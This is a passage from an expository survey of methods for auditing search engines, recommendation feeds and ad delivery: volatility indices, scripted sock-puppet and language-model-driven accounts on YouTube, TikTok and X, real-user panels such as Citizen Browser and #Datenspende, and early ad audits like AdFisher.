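- The article's writer thought the update had mainly hit sites that marketers had optimized for search, which the tools' samples did not represent well. The writer conceded that this did not explain why readings had fallen.

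Under these theories, the cause was in the web, in Google or in the sample, and nobody could rule out any of them from the daily readings.

### Who can check the indices?

Google could settle many of these cases, but its staff have made only general comments about the tools. In January 2016 Gary Illyes of Google agreed that some of them picked up the wrong things. That May, Search Engine Roundtable reported that his colleague John Mueller had said the tools' queries might be a skewed sample, so changes could look bigger than they were. By September 2017 Illyes thought the tools were right most of the time, but he told Search Engine Roundtable's readers on Twitter that "we see low impact updates freak out MozCast" and that it sometimes missed bigger ones. He gave no numbers, and Google had reasons to play down the tools, since it had suggested that they broke its terms of service by scraping.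 Still, his remark fits the cases above, which include both kinds of error.

Complaints from site owners are a weaker check than they were in 2012, because site owners now read the indices. Search Engine Roundtable's *Are The SEO Weather Tools Off Again On Algorithmic Changes?* (2016) describes people reporting an update purely because the tools had spiked. MozCast was above 90°F that weekend, but the writer found no matching wave of ranking complaints. Forum reports also come from people who work on search rankings, whose sites are not typical of the web.

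Agreement between indices is better evidence than a spike in one, but the indices are less independent than they look. Something Inc. (2026), a marketing agency, wrote that 14 trackers had spiked around July 18 and 19, 2026, while Google confirmed nothing. Separate programming mistakes are unlikely to explain spikes in 14 companies' trackers on the same weekend. However, most of these tools scrape Google's result pages, so a change in how Google serves those pages could affect many of them at once. On September 29, 2026, the marketing software company Ahrefs warned that Google had made such a change and that result data might be inconsistent from then on. *User First Intelligence* (2026), a study of search analytics whose observation period included that date, lists the warning among the disturbances to its data.

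In 2016, the company behind Algoroo, another index, described such tools more modestly as "simply an alert system". An alert system can be useful even with many false alarms, provided that somebody then checks the actual search results.

### Keeping the results

Researchers at Stanford University ran a similar daily collection in 2018 but used it to study what Google showed. For *Search Media and Elections* (2019), Metaxa, Park and colleagues searched Google every day for each of the more than 3,000 candidates for US federal office during the six months before the midterm elections. They collected over 4 million links, or about 22,000 a day, which is roughly twice MozCast's rate at its launch.

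The researchers first examined what kinds of sites appeared and how stable the results were, then scored the news sources for partisanship. According to Stanford News' *Search results not biased along party lines, Stanford scholars find* (2019), the scores came from earlier research at Harvard University, in which researchers classed about 44,000 Twitter users as liberal or conservative by whether they retweeted Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump. Most sources were fairly centrist, and the pattern was similar for candidates of both parties. Incumbents' results were much less partisan than challengers'. Winners' results also differed from losers', but this may be entirely because incumbents usually win.

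Similar scores for the two parties don't prove that the ranking was neutral, because the study had no independent standard for which articles Google ought to have shown. It also left campaign websites, social media and encyclopedias out of the partisanship scores. But researchers can argue about these choices and try others, because the links still exist. They can check which sites gained and whose results changed, and apply measures that nobody had in mind when the collection began. They can also use the links to calculate a volatility index with any formula they like, but they can't reconstruct the links from a series of temperatures, which shows only when rankings moved more than usual.

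Moz did store the top ten results, and its analysis of the May 2020 update shows how much they add. A comparison of single days showed LinkedIn losing all its rankings on the second day, but LinkedIn seems to have removed itself from Google's index by accident, and it recovered a day later. The news site MarketWatch gained 19% on the first day, but only because it had dropped the day before. When Moz compared averages for the seven days before and after the update, MarketWatch's gain fell to 3.2%, while Google Play's was 93%. Even the weekly averages showed a 16% loss for LinkedIn, although its rankings were above their earlier average on six of the seven days.

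Meyers warned BenMorel86 that Moz did not always correct stored metrics more than 90 days old, and that an error in counting YouTube results had distorted some of them for two months. Moz did correct the temperatures. A later researcher would need saved pages to redo the YouTube count, and Ulloa and colleagues recommend keeping them.

Archives also let researchers test whether a specific outcome changed around a known date. *Googling for Abortion* (2022) used 14 weeks of results to study which types of location Google showed to people looking for an abortion. The researchers tested whether the mix of four location types changed significantly from each collection date to the next, and compared any shifts with the date Google announced that it had added BERT, a language model, to search. A match in dates would not prove that BERT caused a shift, but the shift would be in something that matters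 to the person searching.

The drawback is that researchers must choose the queries in advance. The 2018 archive consists of searches for candidates, so it doesn't record what Google showed people who were looking for a polling place that autumn.

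## What can scripted accounts show about a recommendation feed?

An auditor can test a search engine with queries chosen in advance, but a recommendation feed, such as YouTube's homepage or TikTok's For You page, has no query. Its content depends largely on what the user has already watched, liked and followed, so the auditor has to give an account a history.

Sock puppet audits of feeds mostly follow the same steps. Auditors create accounts and train them with a script that watches chosen videos or follows chosen users. They then record what the platform recommends, label the recommendations (as misinformation, for instance) and compare accounts whose histories differ in one respect. As in search audits, they need duplicates to measure noise. In *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021) report that when they repeated a run with identical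 settings, only about 70% of the recommended videos were the same.

### Did YouTube's promised changes work?

In March 2021, Tomlein and colleagues at Slovakia's Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies tested whether YouTube had become less likely to recommend misinformation after it pledged to do more about conspiracy theories. Their baseline was an audit by Eslam Hussein, Prerna Juneja and Tanushree Mitra, who had trained YouTube accounts on conspiracy videos in mid-2019 and published their results in 2020. The Slovak team reused that audit's five topics, its videos, its labelling scheme and some of its search queries.

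For each topic, ten accounts each watched 40 videos that promoted a conspiracy theory, for up to 30 minutes per video, and then 40 videos that debunked it. After every second video, each account ran five searches, waiting 20 minutes after each one so that it would not affect the results of the next. Five members of the team labelled 2,914 of the videos that YouTube had offered, giving 1 to a video that promoted the theory, 0 to a neutral one and −1 to one that debunked or mocked it. Each list's score was the average label of its videos, so a lower score means less misinformation.

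The table shows the scores of the top six recommendations after an account had watched conspiracy videos.

| Topic | 2019 | 2021 | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.14 | 0.26 | None |
| Chemtrails | 0.05 | 0.03 | None |
| Flat earth | −0.16 | −0.15 | None |
| Moon landing | −0.08 | −0.32 | Better |
| Vaccines | −0.28 | 0 | Worse |

Across all topics, the recommendations went from −0.07 to −0.04, a change within the range of chance, and search results did not change significantly either. On vaccines, the share of debunking videos among the recommendations fell from 29% to 9%, and the share of promoting videos rose from 1% to 8%.

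This is weak evidence that YouTube broke its promise, because the videos on the site had changed too. The COVID-19 pandemic had produced a lot of new material about vaccines, one flat-earth channel had become more active, and Lana Del Rey had released a song with "Chemtrails" in its title. If there was more misinformation to choose from, an improved algorithm could still have scored no better. YouTube also made large changes to its recommendation system during 2019, and the comparison would miss any that took effect before Hussein's team collected its baseline data. The team also ran each topic once, with 20 training videos instead of 40.

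Comparisons within the 2021 audit are more reliable, because all the data came from one month. Among accounts that watched 9/11 conspiracy videos, the share of recommendations promoting the theory rose from 14% to 43%, then fell to 13% after they watched debunking videos. On vaccines, the share rose from 2% to 13%, then fell to zero. Recommendations did not get significantly worse on the other three topics, and search results did not get significantly worse on any topic. An audit of 9/11 videos alone would therefore have made YouTube look far more prone to filter bubbles than an audit of moon landing videos alone.

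### Political leaning on YouTube and X

In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) applied the method to politics on a much larger scale. They trained more than 100,000 sock puppets in five groups, from left to right. Each one watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos chosen at random from its part of the spectrum. The script then saved the recommendations on the homepage. It also opened a fixed starting video and repeatedly followed the "up next" recommendation, as YouTube's autoplay does.

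There were too many videos to label by hand, so the researchers estimated each video's slant from the people who had shared it on Twitter. They counted how many well-known conservative figures (C) and liberal figures (L) those people followed, and calculated (C − L) / (C + L). For example, 30 conservatives and 10 liberals give a slant of 0.5, in the center-right range. The researchers reported in the 2022 preprint that recommendations leaned the same way as an account's history, especially for right-leaning accounts, and that following the recommendations led to increasingly radical videos.

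Jinyi Ye, Luca Luceri and Emilio Ferrara (2025) audited X during the 2024 US presidential election using 120 scripted accounts. The accounts got their political leaning from the users they followed, and did not like or reply to posts. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) write in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* that new accounts in this audit received more right-leaning content, while established ones mostly saw posts that matched their own politics. An account that already had a leaning could not have revealed the effect on new accounts. Auditors can create a blank account whenever they need one, so scripted accounts are well suited to measuring what a platform shows by default.

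### What would the user have watched anyway?

None of this establishes that a recommender makes people's viewing more partisan. Real users also search, subscribe to channels and follow links from elsewhere. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues object that ordinary sock puppet audits lack a baseline. An account that accepts every recommendation may end up watching partisan videos, but a person with the same tastes might have watched even more partisan ones without recommendations.

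To estimate the difference, the researchers selected 125 users from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose browsing had been recorded. Of these users, 32 watched mostly centrist news and 93 mostly far-right news. For each user, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the same 60 videos the user had watched, in the same order. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos in the user's history. The other three chose from YouTube's recommendations: one always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one at random from the homepage. The researchers repeated this two or three times for most users to allow for noise.

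The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, on average, than the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for centrist viewers and largest for the people who watched the most far-right content. In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations practically disappeared from the sidebar within 30 videos, however long the history was, but they lasted longer on the homepage, particularly after a long history.

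These findings conflict less than they seem to with those of Haroon and colleagues, because the two studies mostly made different comparisons. In an invented example, 80% of what a person watches is far-right, as are 40% of the videos YouTube recommends to them and 5% of those it recommends to a centrist. The recommendations follow the user's politics, since 40% is more than 5%, but they are also milder than the user's own choices, since 40% is less than 80%.

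The studies disagree about whether recommendations become more extreme the longer a user follows them. Haroon and colleagues reported that they did, but Hosseinmardi and colleagues found no such trend over 60 videos. The difference may come from how the accounts were trained. Haroon's accounts were logged out and had watched only 30-second pieces of political video, while Hosseinmardi's were logged in and had a real person's mixed viewing history.

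The histories used in the counterfactual bot experiment don't show what people would have watched without a recommender, because YouTube was already recommending videos to the people in the panel and they presumably clicked on some of them. The experiment shows what happens when someone hands over every choice to YouTube, not what would happen if YouTube stopped recommending videos. It would also miss a slow effect on people's tastes. If years of recommendations had led someone to like far-right videos, the study would count that as the person's own preference.

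Haroon and colleagues defend trained sock puppets as a compromise between accounts with no history and data from real users. Accounts with no history miss the feedback between what a user watches and what the platform then recommends. Data from real users includes that feedback but can't separate the platform's influence from the user's. The auditor decides everything a sock puppet does, so a difference between two sock puppets must come from the platform or from noise.

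Because researchers know everything a scripted account has done, they can also catch false statements by the platform. *Beyond the Checkbox* cites research on the reasons TikTok gives for its recommendations. For 34% of the videos shown to certain test accounts, TikTok gave the reason that the user had commented on similar videos, but those accounts had never commented on anything. To notice this with a real user, researchers would have needed the user's full comment history.

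### Settings that change the result

Scripted accounts still need to behave realistically, since a recommender may respond differently to an account that behaves oddly. *Auditing the audits* (2024) examined this on a simulated platform that resembled Twitter, used a recommender designed to maximize engagement and drew on data about real users' behaviour. On a simulated platform, researchers can check an audit's estimates against what the simulated users see, which outsiders can't do on X. The study varied each scripted account's number of friends and session length, and concluded that audits need realistic values for such settings.

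Errors in the script can do more damage than unrealistic settings. When Mosnar and colleagues repeated earlier TikTok audits, they noticed that some accounts had watched a smaller share of the videos they were supposed to be interested in than of the other videos. That would have signaled the opposite of what the auditors intended.

They found a different problem in their own audit when they used European data protection law to request TikTok's records of their accounts. The records matched the list of watched videos almost exactly, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts used only through the website. If the recommender never received those likes, the audit could not fairly compare the effect of liking a video with the effect of watching it. Few auditors can see inside a platform to confirm that training an account worked, so requesting the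 account's data is a valuable check.

### Accounts run by language models

Older scripts chose what to watch by simple rules, such as whether a hashtag was on a list. Several recent audits use a language model instead, so an account can react to videos that nobody has labelled. This also makes a large audit much easier to repeat.

Pecher and colleagues, also at KInIT, ran 68 accounts on TikTok in September 2025 and January 2026. Most had an interest in one of four topics (flat earth, vaccines, climate change or US politics) and took one side. Each of these accounts first searched for its topic and watched 25 suitable videos. After a day's pause, it browsed the For You page for up to an hour a day, for 15 days in most cases. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 classified each video's topic and stance from its description and a transcript of its audio. Following a fixed rule, the account then watched, liked and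 bookmarked videos that matched its interests and skipped the others after a second or two.

Half of the 64 accounts in the main experiment had also watched cooking videos during training, as a neutral comparison, and cooking soon took over their feeds. The other 32 had trained only on their topic. Those interested in US politics received 5,117 political videos. The flat-earth accounts received 735 videos on their topic, the vaccine accounts 126 and the climate accounts six. (An appendix gives different totals, including 3,010 for politics and three for climate change, but the order is the same.)

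The researchers suggest that TikTok may suppress topics associated with misinformation. Popularity alone can't explain the pattern, because vaccine hashtags were far more popular than flat-earth ones. But TikTok may simply have responded to the accounts' likes. All these accounts also watched and liked any cooking video they came across, so every cooking video added to their apparent interest in food. An account that saw hardly any climate videos had hardly any chance to show an interest in them. A group of climate accounts that ignored cooking videos would have tested this explanation.

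Four other accounts were scripted to show interest in both sides of US politics, and they mostly received left-leaning videos. An earlier audit by Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues found that TikTok's recommendations leaned toward Republican content during the 2024 presidential race. The algorithm may have changed between the two audits, but the news had also changed, and the audits used different methods. Pecher and colleagues think that events in the United States may partly explain their result, and that only an audit lasting months could show a long-term trend.

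KInIT's *D4.1 Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026) describes the software behind this work. The software also runs on YouTube Shorts, but both audits the report presents in detail are of TikTok. For Shorts, Pecher and colleagues cite a study of videos about the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's presidential election, in which recommendations quickly shifted to entertainment and other non-political subjects.

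The second TikTok audit compared accounts of minors and adults with identical interests. TikTok closely matched undisclosed promotional videos to minors' interests, but it did not appear to target minors with formally labelled advertisements.

### An audit of X with synthetic personas

The KInIT accounts used a model to classify videos but followed a fixed rule for what to do next. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) let a model choose the action as well. They wrote 14 personas based on US census data and political surveys, each with an age, gender, home, education and set of political views. From November 5 to 28, 2024, accounts with these personas used X in ten-minute sessions. For every post, OpenAI's GPT-4o read the persona and decided whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies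 or ignore it.

Each account split its time equally between X's algorithmic For You feed and the Following feed, which shows posts from followed users in reverse chronological order. The table shows how much more common each kind of post was in the For You feed. For instance, right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the Following feed, so an increase of 23.3% means they made up about 18% of the For You feed.

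| Kind of post | All accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarizing | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

\* Not statistically significant.

The For You feed also includes posts from users the account does not follow, so these figures measure the effect of switching feeds, not ranking alone. The breakdown by political leaning is based on only eight left-leaning and six right-leaning personas.

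Here too, the length of the audit affected the findings. On an account's first day, left-leaning posts were 21.7% less common in the For You feed, a statistically significant difference. Over the whole period, the difference shrank to 6.1% and was no longer significant. Researchers who stopped after one day would have reported that X suppressed left-leaning posts for its users in general.

The design also included copies of the same persona that followed identical instructions but showed X a different age, gender or location, a test that would be nearly impossible with real people. None of these signals had an average effect that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as expected by chance, and the effects went in different directions. The researchers call this analysis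 exploratory because they planned only 20 accounts per group.

### How human do the agents need to be?

Morosini and colleagues' agents used X in unusual ways. They opened the replies to 57% of posts, liked 6%, and followed an author 13 times in more than 240,000 decisions. Their instructions were to react to at least one post in five, but they reacted to 63%. The model also judged each post without memory of the previous ones.

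This could have affected the most striking number in the table. If left-leaning agents often opened the replies to posts that a left-leaning person would find outrageous, X may have counted this as interest and shown them more such posts. A real user might have scrolled past. The researchers accept that the model's habits may have influenced the size of the effects. They argue that an audit needs copies that behave consistently and are realistic enough to trigger personalization, not a faithful imitation of a person.

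That defence works well for the test of age, gender and location, in which the same odd behaviour occurs on both sides of the comparison, though the oddness cancels out only if it adds the same amount to each side. The defence is less convincing for a claim about what left-leaning people see on X, because nobody has shown that they use X like these agents.

Labelling introduces further errors. In tests on 350 videos, GPT-4.1 identified the topics correctly 95% to 98% of the time, but the researchers had found those videos by searching for obvious phrases. Small error rates also matter more when a topic is rare. The model was wrong in 5% of the vaccine test cases, and every error was a false positive. In the TikTok audit's appendix, only 121 of about 10,000 videos (1.2%) recommended to the vaccine accounts have the vaccine label, so many of the 121 could be mistakes. In its audit of advertising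 to minors, KInIT dropped politics because its model performed poorly on AI-generated satire and videos about Pakistani politics. Human labellers also found some of these videos difficult.

Automatic labels still save a lot of work. Tomlein and colleagues labelled fewer than 3,000 videos by hand, while the 68 TikTok accounts encountered more than 80,000. Keeping the accounts running remains laborious, and adding a language model does little to change that. The TikTok team rented 100 residential internet addresses, ran its models on cloud machines with graphics processors, repaired the software when TikTok changed its pages, and sometimes took over an account by remote desktop to get past a failed login. Morosini and colleagues planned 1,120 accounts but could create only 826, because the rest failed X's verification, and the average account was active for 13 days out of 24.

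Using language models also makes an audit harder to repeat later. Both teams used models hosted by OpenAI, and a later audit may have to use a different version. If its results differ, the cause could be a change in the platform, the content or how the model judges that content. Auditors can partly address this by saving the videos and transcripts and relabelling them with the new model. They can't redo the accounts' choices this way, because a different model would have liked different posts and the platform would then have shown a different feed.

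## What do panels of real users show that scripted accounts cannot?

Morosini and colleagues could not say how closely their left-leaning agents resembled left-leaning people on X. A panel avoids that problem by using real users who let researchers record what a platform shows them. These users bring their own queries, friends and habits, which an auditor would otherwise have to invent. Researchers can also use a panel to separate exposure (what a system shows a user) from engagement (what the user then clicks, watches or visits).

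### Recording pages and donating data

Most panels rely on a browser extension. *GESIS Surf* (Ramirez, Mangold and Stier, 2026) describes one that the German social science institute GESIS has run with more than 1,000 participants for over two years. The extension saves the code of each page as the participant's browser displays it, along with clicks and scrolling. Recording only web addresses and downloading the pages later would be cheaper, but a researcher's computer might then get a paywall, a logged-out version or different personalized content. According to Ramirez and colleagues, these differences distort the results more than the delay does.

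An extension can also run the researchers' queries in participants' browsers, using the participants' real accounts and locations.

In data donation, users give researchers a copy of the data that a platform already holds about them. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, used a similar method in 2018, when their extension collected Google's log of each participant's clicks. The log included clicks from before the participant joined, which the extension could not have recorded itself. But it did not include the search results that people saw and ignored, and by 2020 Google had changed the system so much that the researchers needed another method. Donated records can also have gaps that the donor doesn't notice. For instance, TikTok's records of Mosnar and colleagues' test accounts left out most of the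 accounts' likes and follows.

### What Google showed and what people chose

Robertson and colleagues studied Google Search during two US election seasons, in October to December 2018 and April to December 2020. They surveyed people about their politics and paid those who installed the extension. The polling company YouGov recruited the first group, with extra strong partisans by design. The second came from a larger survey with quotas for race, gender and age. The extension saved 105,327 result pages from 276 people in 2018 and 227,659 from 459 people in 2020. (These figures come from the 2022 preprint. The study appeared in *Nature* in 2023 with 275 and 418 people, as Stening (2023) reported for Northeastern University.)

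The researchers compared the links on the first page of results, the results that people followed within a minute, and all the websites in their browser history, however they reached them. Each news site had a score from −1 (only Democrats shared it on Twitter) to 1 (only Republicans did).

When scoring result pages, the researchers gave more weight to links near the top. They averaged the scores of the first link, the first two, the first three and so on, and then averaged those averages. For example, a page with three news links that score 0.6, 0 and 0 would score 0.37 if the partisan link came first and 0.07 if it came last.

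The table shows the partisan gap, which is the average score for strong Republicans minus the average for strong Democrats.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Results that Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results that people followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news sites that people visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In both years, the gap in what people visited was more than three times the gap in what Google showed them. Controlling for demographics and search terms largely removed the small differences in exposure, but not the differences in clicks. Strong Republicans still followed more right-leaning results than independents did, by 0.09 in 2018 and 0.06 in 2020, while strong Democrats did not differ significantly from independents. On the same scale, Fox News and the further-right site Breitbart are 0.134 apart.

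Scripted accounts could not have revealed this gap between exposure and engagement, because they click on whatever auditors program them to click. Any gap they produced would have reflected only the auditors' assumptions about partisans.

Matter, Hodler and Ladwig (2022), in *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections*, gave artificial users different politics and browsing histories and had them all enter the same election queries every day. Google favoured local news and websites the user had visited before, but did not generally favour sites that matched the user's ideology. In the Northeastern team's earlier test, by contrast, a news site did not rise in the results for accounts that kept clicking on it. Scripted accounts can isolate the effect of a browsing history, which Robertson's panel could not do. But because the accounts in the 2020 study all entered the same queries,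 it could not show whether Republicans and Democrats search for different things.

Robertson and colleagues concluded that users' own choices, more than Google's algorithm, drove their engagement with partisan news. The conclusion is convincing for the search results that people followed, because the researchers had saved the lists those people chose from. It is less convincing for the browser histories, which also include visits that began with a link on Facebook or another site. A different algorithm may therefore have led users to some of the pages that the study counts as their own choice.

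The panel also recorded visits to unreliable news. In each wave, about 12% of participants (roughly 40 people in 2018 and 80 in 2020) accounted for 90% of these visits. If a few of those people had left the panel, the estimates could have changed noticeably.

Another browsing study, *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022), also suggests that Google Search does not limit people to news sites with like-minded readers. It placed participants on a political scale from 0 to 10 and found that the people who reached a news site through Google were more politically mixed than those who arrived in other ways, with an average variance of 3.59 compared with 2.92.

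### The same queries from 1,700 browsers

In Robertson's study, people saw different results partly because they had typed different queries. A German project, #Datenspende ("data donation"), removed that difference by choosing the queries itself. Its volunteers installed a plug-in that searched Google and Google News for seven political parties and nine politicians every four hours while the browser was open.

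*What did you see?* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, 2018) reports that people installed the plug-in 4,384 times after the news site Spiegel Online and other partners publicized it. The analysis covers the five weeks before the federal election of September 24, 2017. An early version for Firefox gave every user the same ID, so the researchers discarded about a third of the Google Search data. After further cleaning, they had 302,813 lists of Google results from 1,705 users.

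When two volunteers searched for the same politician at the same time, they shared between 7.2 and 8.1 links on average, out of about nine. The overlap was smaller for parties, from 4.7 links for Die Linke to 7.0 for the AfD. Much of this smaller overlap was due to location, since Google often showed people the party's local branch. Without the local pages, the average difference between two lists fell from 3.1 links to 1.0 for the Greens and from 3.6 to 1.8 for the CDU.

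Krafft and colleagues called the remaining links the "scope for personalization" and concluded that Google was not isolating people in filter bubbles. The volunteers had no duplicate accounts to measure noise, so actual personalization was probably smaller than this. But a small group could have had very different results even with a high average overlap.

The researchers looked for such groups and found one they hadn't planned for. Some users in Germany received results partly in English or Russian. A user in France who searched for the CSU, a Bavarian party, got links to Charles Sturt University and Colorado State University. For one query, people whom Google treated as English speakers got similar results in Germany, Denmark and Britain, while their German-speaking neighbours got different ones. The likely cause was the language setting in their Google accounts. An auditor using scripted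 accounts would have discovered this only if they had thought to vary that setting.

The project also affected the data it was meant to observe. After the plug-in launched, Google Trends, which tracks how often people search for a term, showed a rise in searches for two of the less prominent politicians and for the Greens' full name.

### Facebook feeds during an election

Facebook is harder to study than Google Search because so much of a feed depends on a person's friends, groups and followed pages. *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021) describes Citizen Browser, a desktop program that The Markup, an American news organization, built to record a panel's feeds during and after the 2020 presidential election. More than 1,000 paid panelists installed the program and signed in to Facebook through it. One to three times a day, it opened their homepage and the pages where Facebook suggests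 groups and pages to follow, and saved what appeared.

The program didn't record what panelists did on Facebook, so it measured exposure but not engagement. Its measure of exposure was also approximate, because the program loaded the feed whether or not the panelist was at the computer. It captured what Facebook would have shown the panelist at that moment, which the panelist may never have seen.

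After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, The Markup found that very few news stories about it had reached both Trump and Biden voters in the panel. The cause of this split was unclear. Trump voters may have had more friends who shared right-wing sites, and Facebook's ranking may have widened the difference, narrowed it or left it unchanged. The Markup said it could not tell why Facebook had shown any particular item, except where Facebook gave a reason.

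To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers would need to know which posts were available to each person as well as which ones appeared. Scripted accounts with identical friends and follows can come closer to isolating it. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' YouTube experiment combined panels with scripted accounts by giving bots the viewing histories of panel members.

### Who agrees to be watched

The Markup (2020) had planned a nationally representative panel of 1,200 people, but about 95% of those it approached did not join. Some lacked a suitable computer or browser, and many did not want an outside program on their machine. The panel underrepresented Trump voters, who made up 28% of it though Trump had won 47% of the vote, and Hispanic people, who made up 5.6% of it compared with 16.4% of the population.

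Researchers can partly correct such imbalances by weighting, or counting members of under-represented groups more heavily. The weight is a group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel, so each Hispanic panelist would count 16.4 / 5.62 = 2.9 times. Fewer than 60 people would then represent a sixth of the population, and anything unusual about them would count almost three times as much. Weighting also assumes that the people who joined resemble those in the same group who refused. If people who distrust researchers see different content on Facebook, weighting by ethnicity or education will not correct for that difference.

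Weighting cannot correct for people the software excludes. Robertson's study and Citizen Browser both covered only desktop and laptop computers. The Markup cited a 2019 Pew Research Center survey in which about a quarter of Black and Hispanic households depended on smartphones for internet access, compared with 12% of white households. Even people who own both a computer and a smartphone may see different things on each.

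Informed consent takes more than a signature, since few people know how much their browsing reveals. The National Internet Observatory, a standing panel at Northeastern University, explains what it collects and then quizzes volunteers to check that they have understood, its head, David Lazer, says in the university's *NULab Founding Co-Director David Lazer Discusses National Internet Observatory Project*. Participants can leave at any time, but the observatory will keep the data it already has, according to its *FAQ*.

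The Observatory replaces names with numbers but does not promise anonymity, because people sometimes search for their own names. It therefore lets approved researchers analyse individual records only on its own computers. Citizen Browser's software removed names, comments and photos before anyone saw the data, and deleted the originals after a month. These steps also protected panelists' friends, who had never agreed to take part. The GESIS extension masks data before it leaves the participant's device. For a bank's website, for example, it sends the site's name but not the page. Participants can also pause recording for 15 minutes at a time.

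All of these protections reduce the information researchers get. If a redaction program removes too much, nobody can recover the missing material once the originals are gone. Participants are also likely to pause recording for the pages they find most sensitive, so the missing pages are not a random sample.

Recruiting a new panel for every study is expensive, which is one argument for a standing panel. According to the National Internet Observatory's *For Researchers*, about 10,000 people have taken part in its panel since November 2022, and 2,000 to 3,000 are currently active. The Observatory offers researchers data on browsing and on Google and Bing searches, including the AI summaries that people saw. The description of an August 2026 workshop, *Studying social experiences online with the National Internet Observatory*, also lists data on phone apps, social media and conversations with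 AI systems.

Phones remain difficult even for the Observatory. Many shut down background apps to save battery, so its Android app keeps turning off unless participants change their settings, and the steps differ between manufacturers.

### Has the platform changed, or the panel?

A panel that is already running can record a change as it happens. After the 2020 election, Facebook paused political advertising across the United States. On December 15, it announced that advertisers could again reach voters in Georgia, where two Senate seats were still undecided (Schiff, *An Update on the Georgia Runoff Elections*, 2020). The Markup had been recording the feeds of Georgia users since late November. There were 58 of these users, according to an extract republished by the Social Science Research Council.

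In the first half of December, the most common election content in these feeds came mainly from news outlets such as CNN and *The Wall Street Journal*. The Markup's *In Georgia, Facebook's Changes Brought Back a Partisan News Feed* (2021) reported that after December 16, just over a third of the most common sources were partisan campaign sites that were buying ads. Scripted accounts might also have detected the ads' return, but they could not have shown how prominent the ads became in real Georgians' feeds.

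The ads almost certainly returned because Facebook allowed them. It is harder to say whether they also displaced news, since The Markup's *Launching Citizen Browser* notes that Facebook changed its feed algorithm in the same month. Data from panelists in other states could help separate the two effects, because a nationwide algorithm change would have affected their feeds too, but the advertising rule changed only in Georgia. The comparison would still be imperfect because no other state had a Senate runoff.

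Turnover in a panel can change its results even when the platform has changed nothing. In a hypothetical panel of 100 people, 60 Biden voters each see 10% right-leaning news and 40 Trump voters each see 50%, for an average of 26%. If 20 more Trump voters replace 20 of the Biden voters, the average rises to 34%, although nobody's feed has changed. The Markup replaced people who dropped out of Citizen Browser, so its panel's membership changed from month to month.

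Temporary absences have the same effect. Far fewer #Datenspende volunteers had their browsers open at weekends, so Krafft and colleagues left out every weekend except that of the election. Bavaria was on summer holiday for the first four of the five weeks, and few volunteers there took part. The researchers suspected this shortage was why the CSU's results contained so few local pages. If Bavarians had returned in large numbers for the last week, Google might have seemed to start favouring the CSU's local branches just before the election.

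Robertson measured a partisan gap in visits to news sites of 0.206 in 2018 and 0.134 in 2020. This drop is weak evidence that Americans' reading became less partisan, because the two waves had different participants and recruiters, and the second lasted much longer. Both waves also excluded people whose data covered less than ten days, which removed the search results of 30 people in 2018 and 182 in 2020.

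The simplest protection is to compare only people who were on the panel both before and after the suspected change. Researchers can also weight each group to a constant share of the panel, which would bring the invented average back to 26%. But people who stay for years may be unusual, and their own interests change, especially after an election. Running a few scripted accounts with fixed behaviour alongside the panel would add a further check, because panel turnover cannot affect what those accounts are shown.

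## How did ad audits isolate the choices of the delivery algorithm?

The Markup's panel recorded the ads in people's Facebook feeds, but The Markup usually could not tell why Facebook had shown a particular ad to a particular person, because the advertiser and the platform both influence who sees an ad. The advertiser chooses a target audience, such as all adults in North Carolina. The platform then chooses which members of that audience get the ad, a step called ad delivery.

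Facebook makes this choice through an automated auction. Each time it can show a user an ad, it compares all the ads whose target audience includes that user, and the ad with the highest "total value" wins. Total value is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will click (or take another action the advertiser wants), plus a score for the ad's quality. Advertisers usually set a budget and let Facebook do the bidding. Two ads with the same budget and target audience can reach very different people because Facebook predicts different responses to them.

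Advertisers can also discriminate on their own. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica bought housing ads on Facebook that excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities". They showed that Facebook's targeting tools allowed such exclusions, but they didn't test how its algorithm behaves when an advertiser excludes nobody. To test that, an auditor has to keep the target audience the same and measure who receives the ad.

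### Early audits from the user's side

The first ad audits examined the ads that users saw. Latanya Sweeney's study of names and arrest records, *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), could not separate the advertisers' choices from Google's.

Amit Datta, Michael Carl Tschantz and Anupam Datta added random assignment. Their tool AdFisher, described in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014), runs automated browsers and randomly divides them into groups. It might set the gender in Google's Ad Settings to female for one group and male for the other. All the browsers then visit a news site and save the ads, usually from *The Times of India* because it showed five text ads per page.

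Auditors who compare thousands of ads will always find some difference between two groups. AdFisher therefore trains a classifier to guess a browser's group from its ads, then tests the classifier on browsers it was not trained on. To check whether the classifier's success could be luck, the program runs a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the guesses fit the shuffled labels at least as well as the real ones. Suppose the classifier correctly sorts ten browsers, five from each group. There are 252 ways to assign the labels and only one matches every guess, so the probability of doing this by luck is 1 in 252, or about 0.4%.

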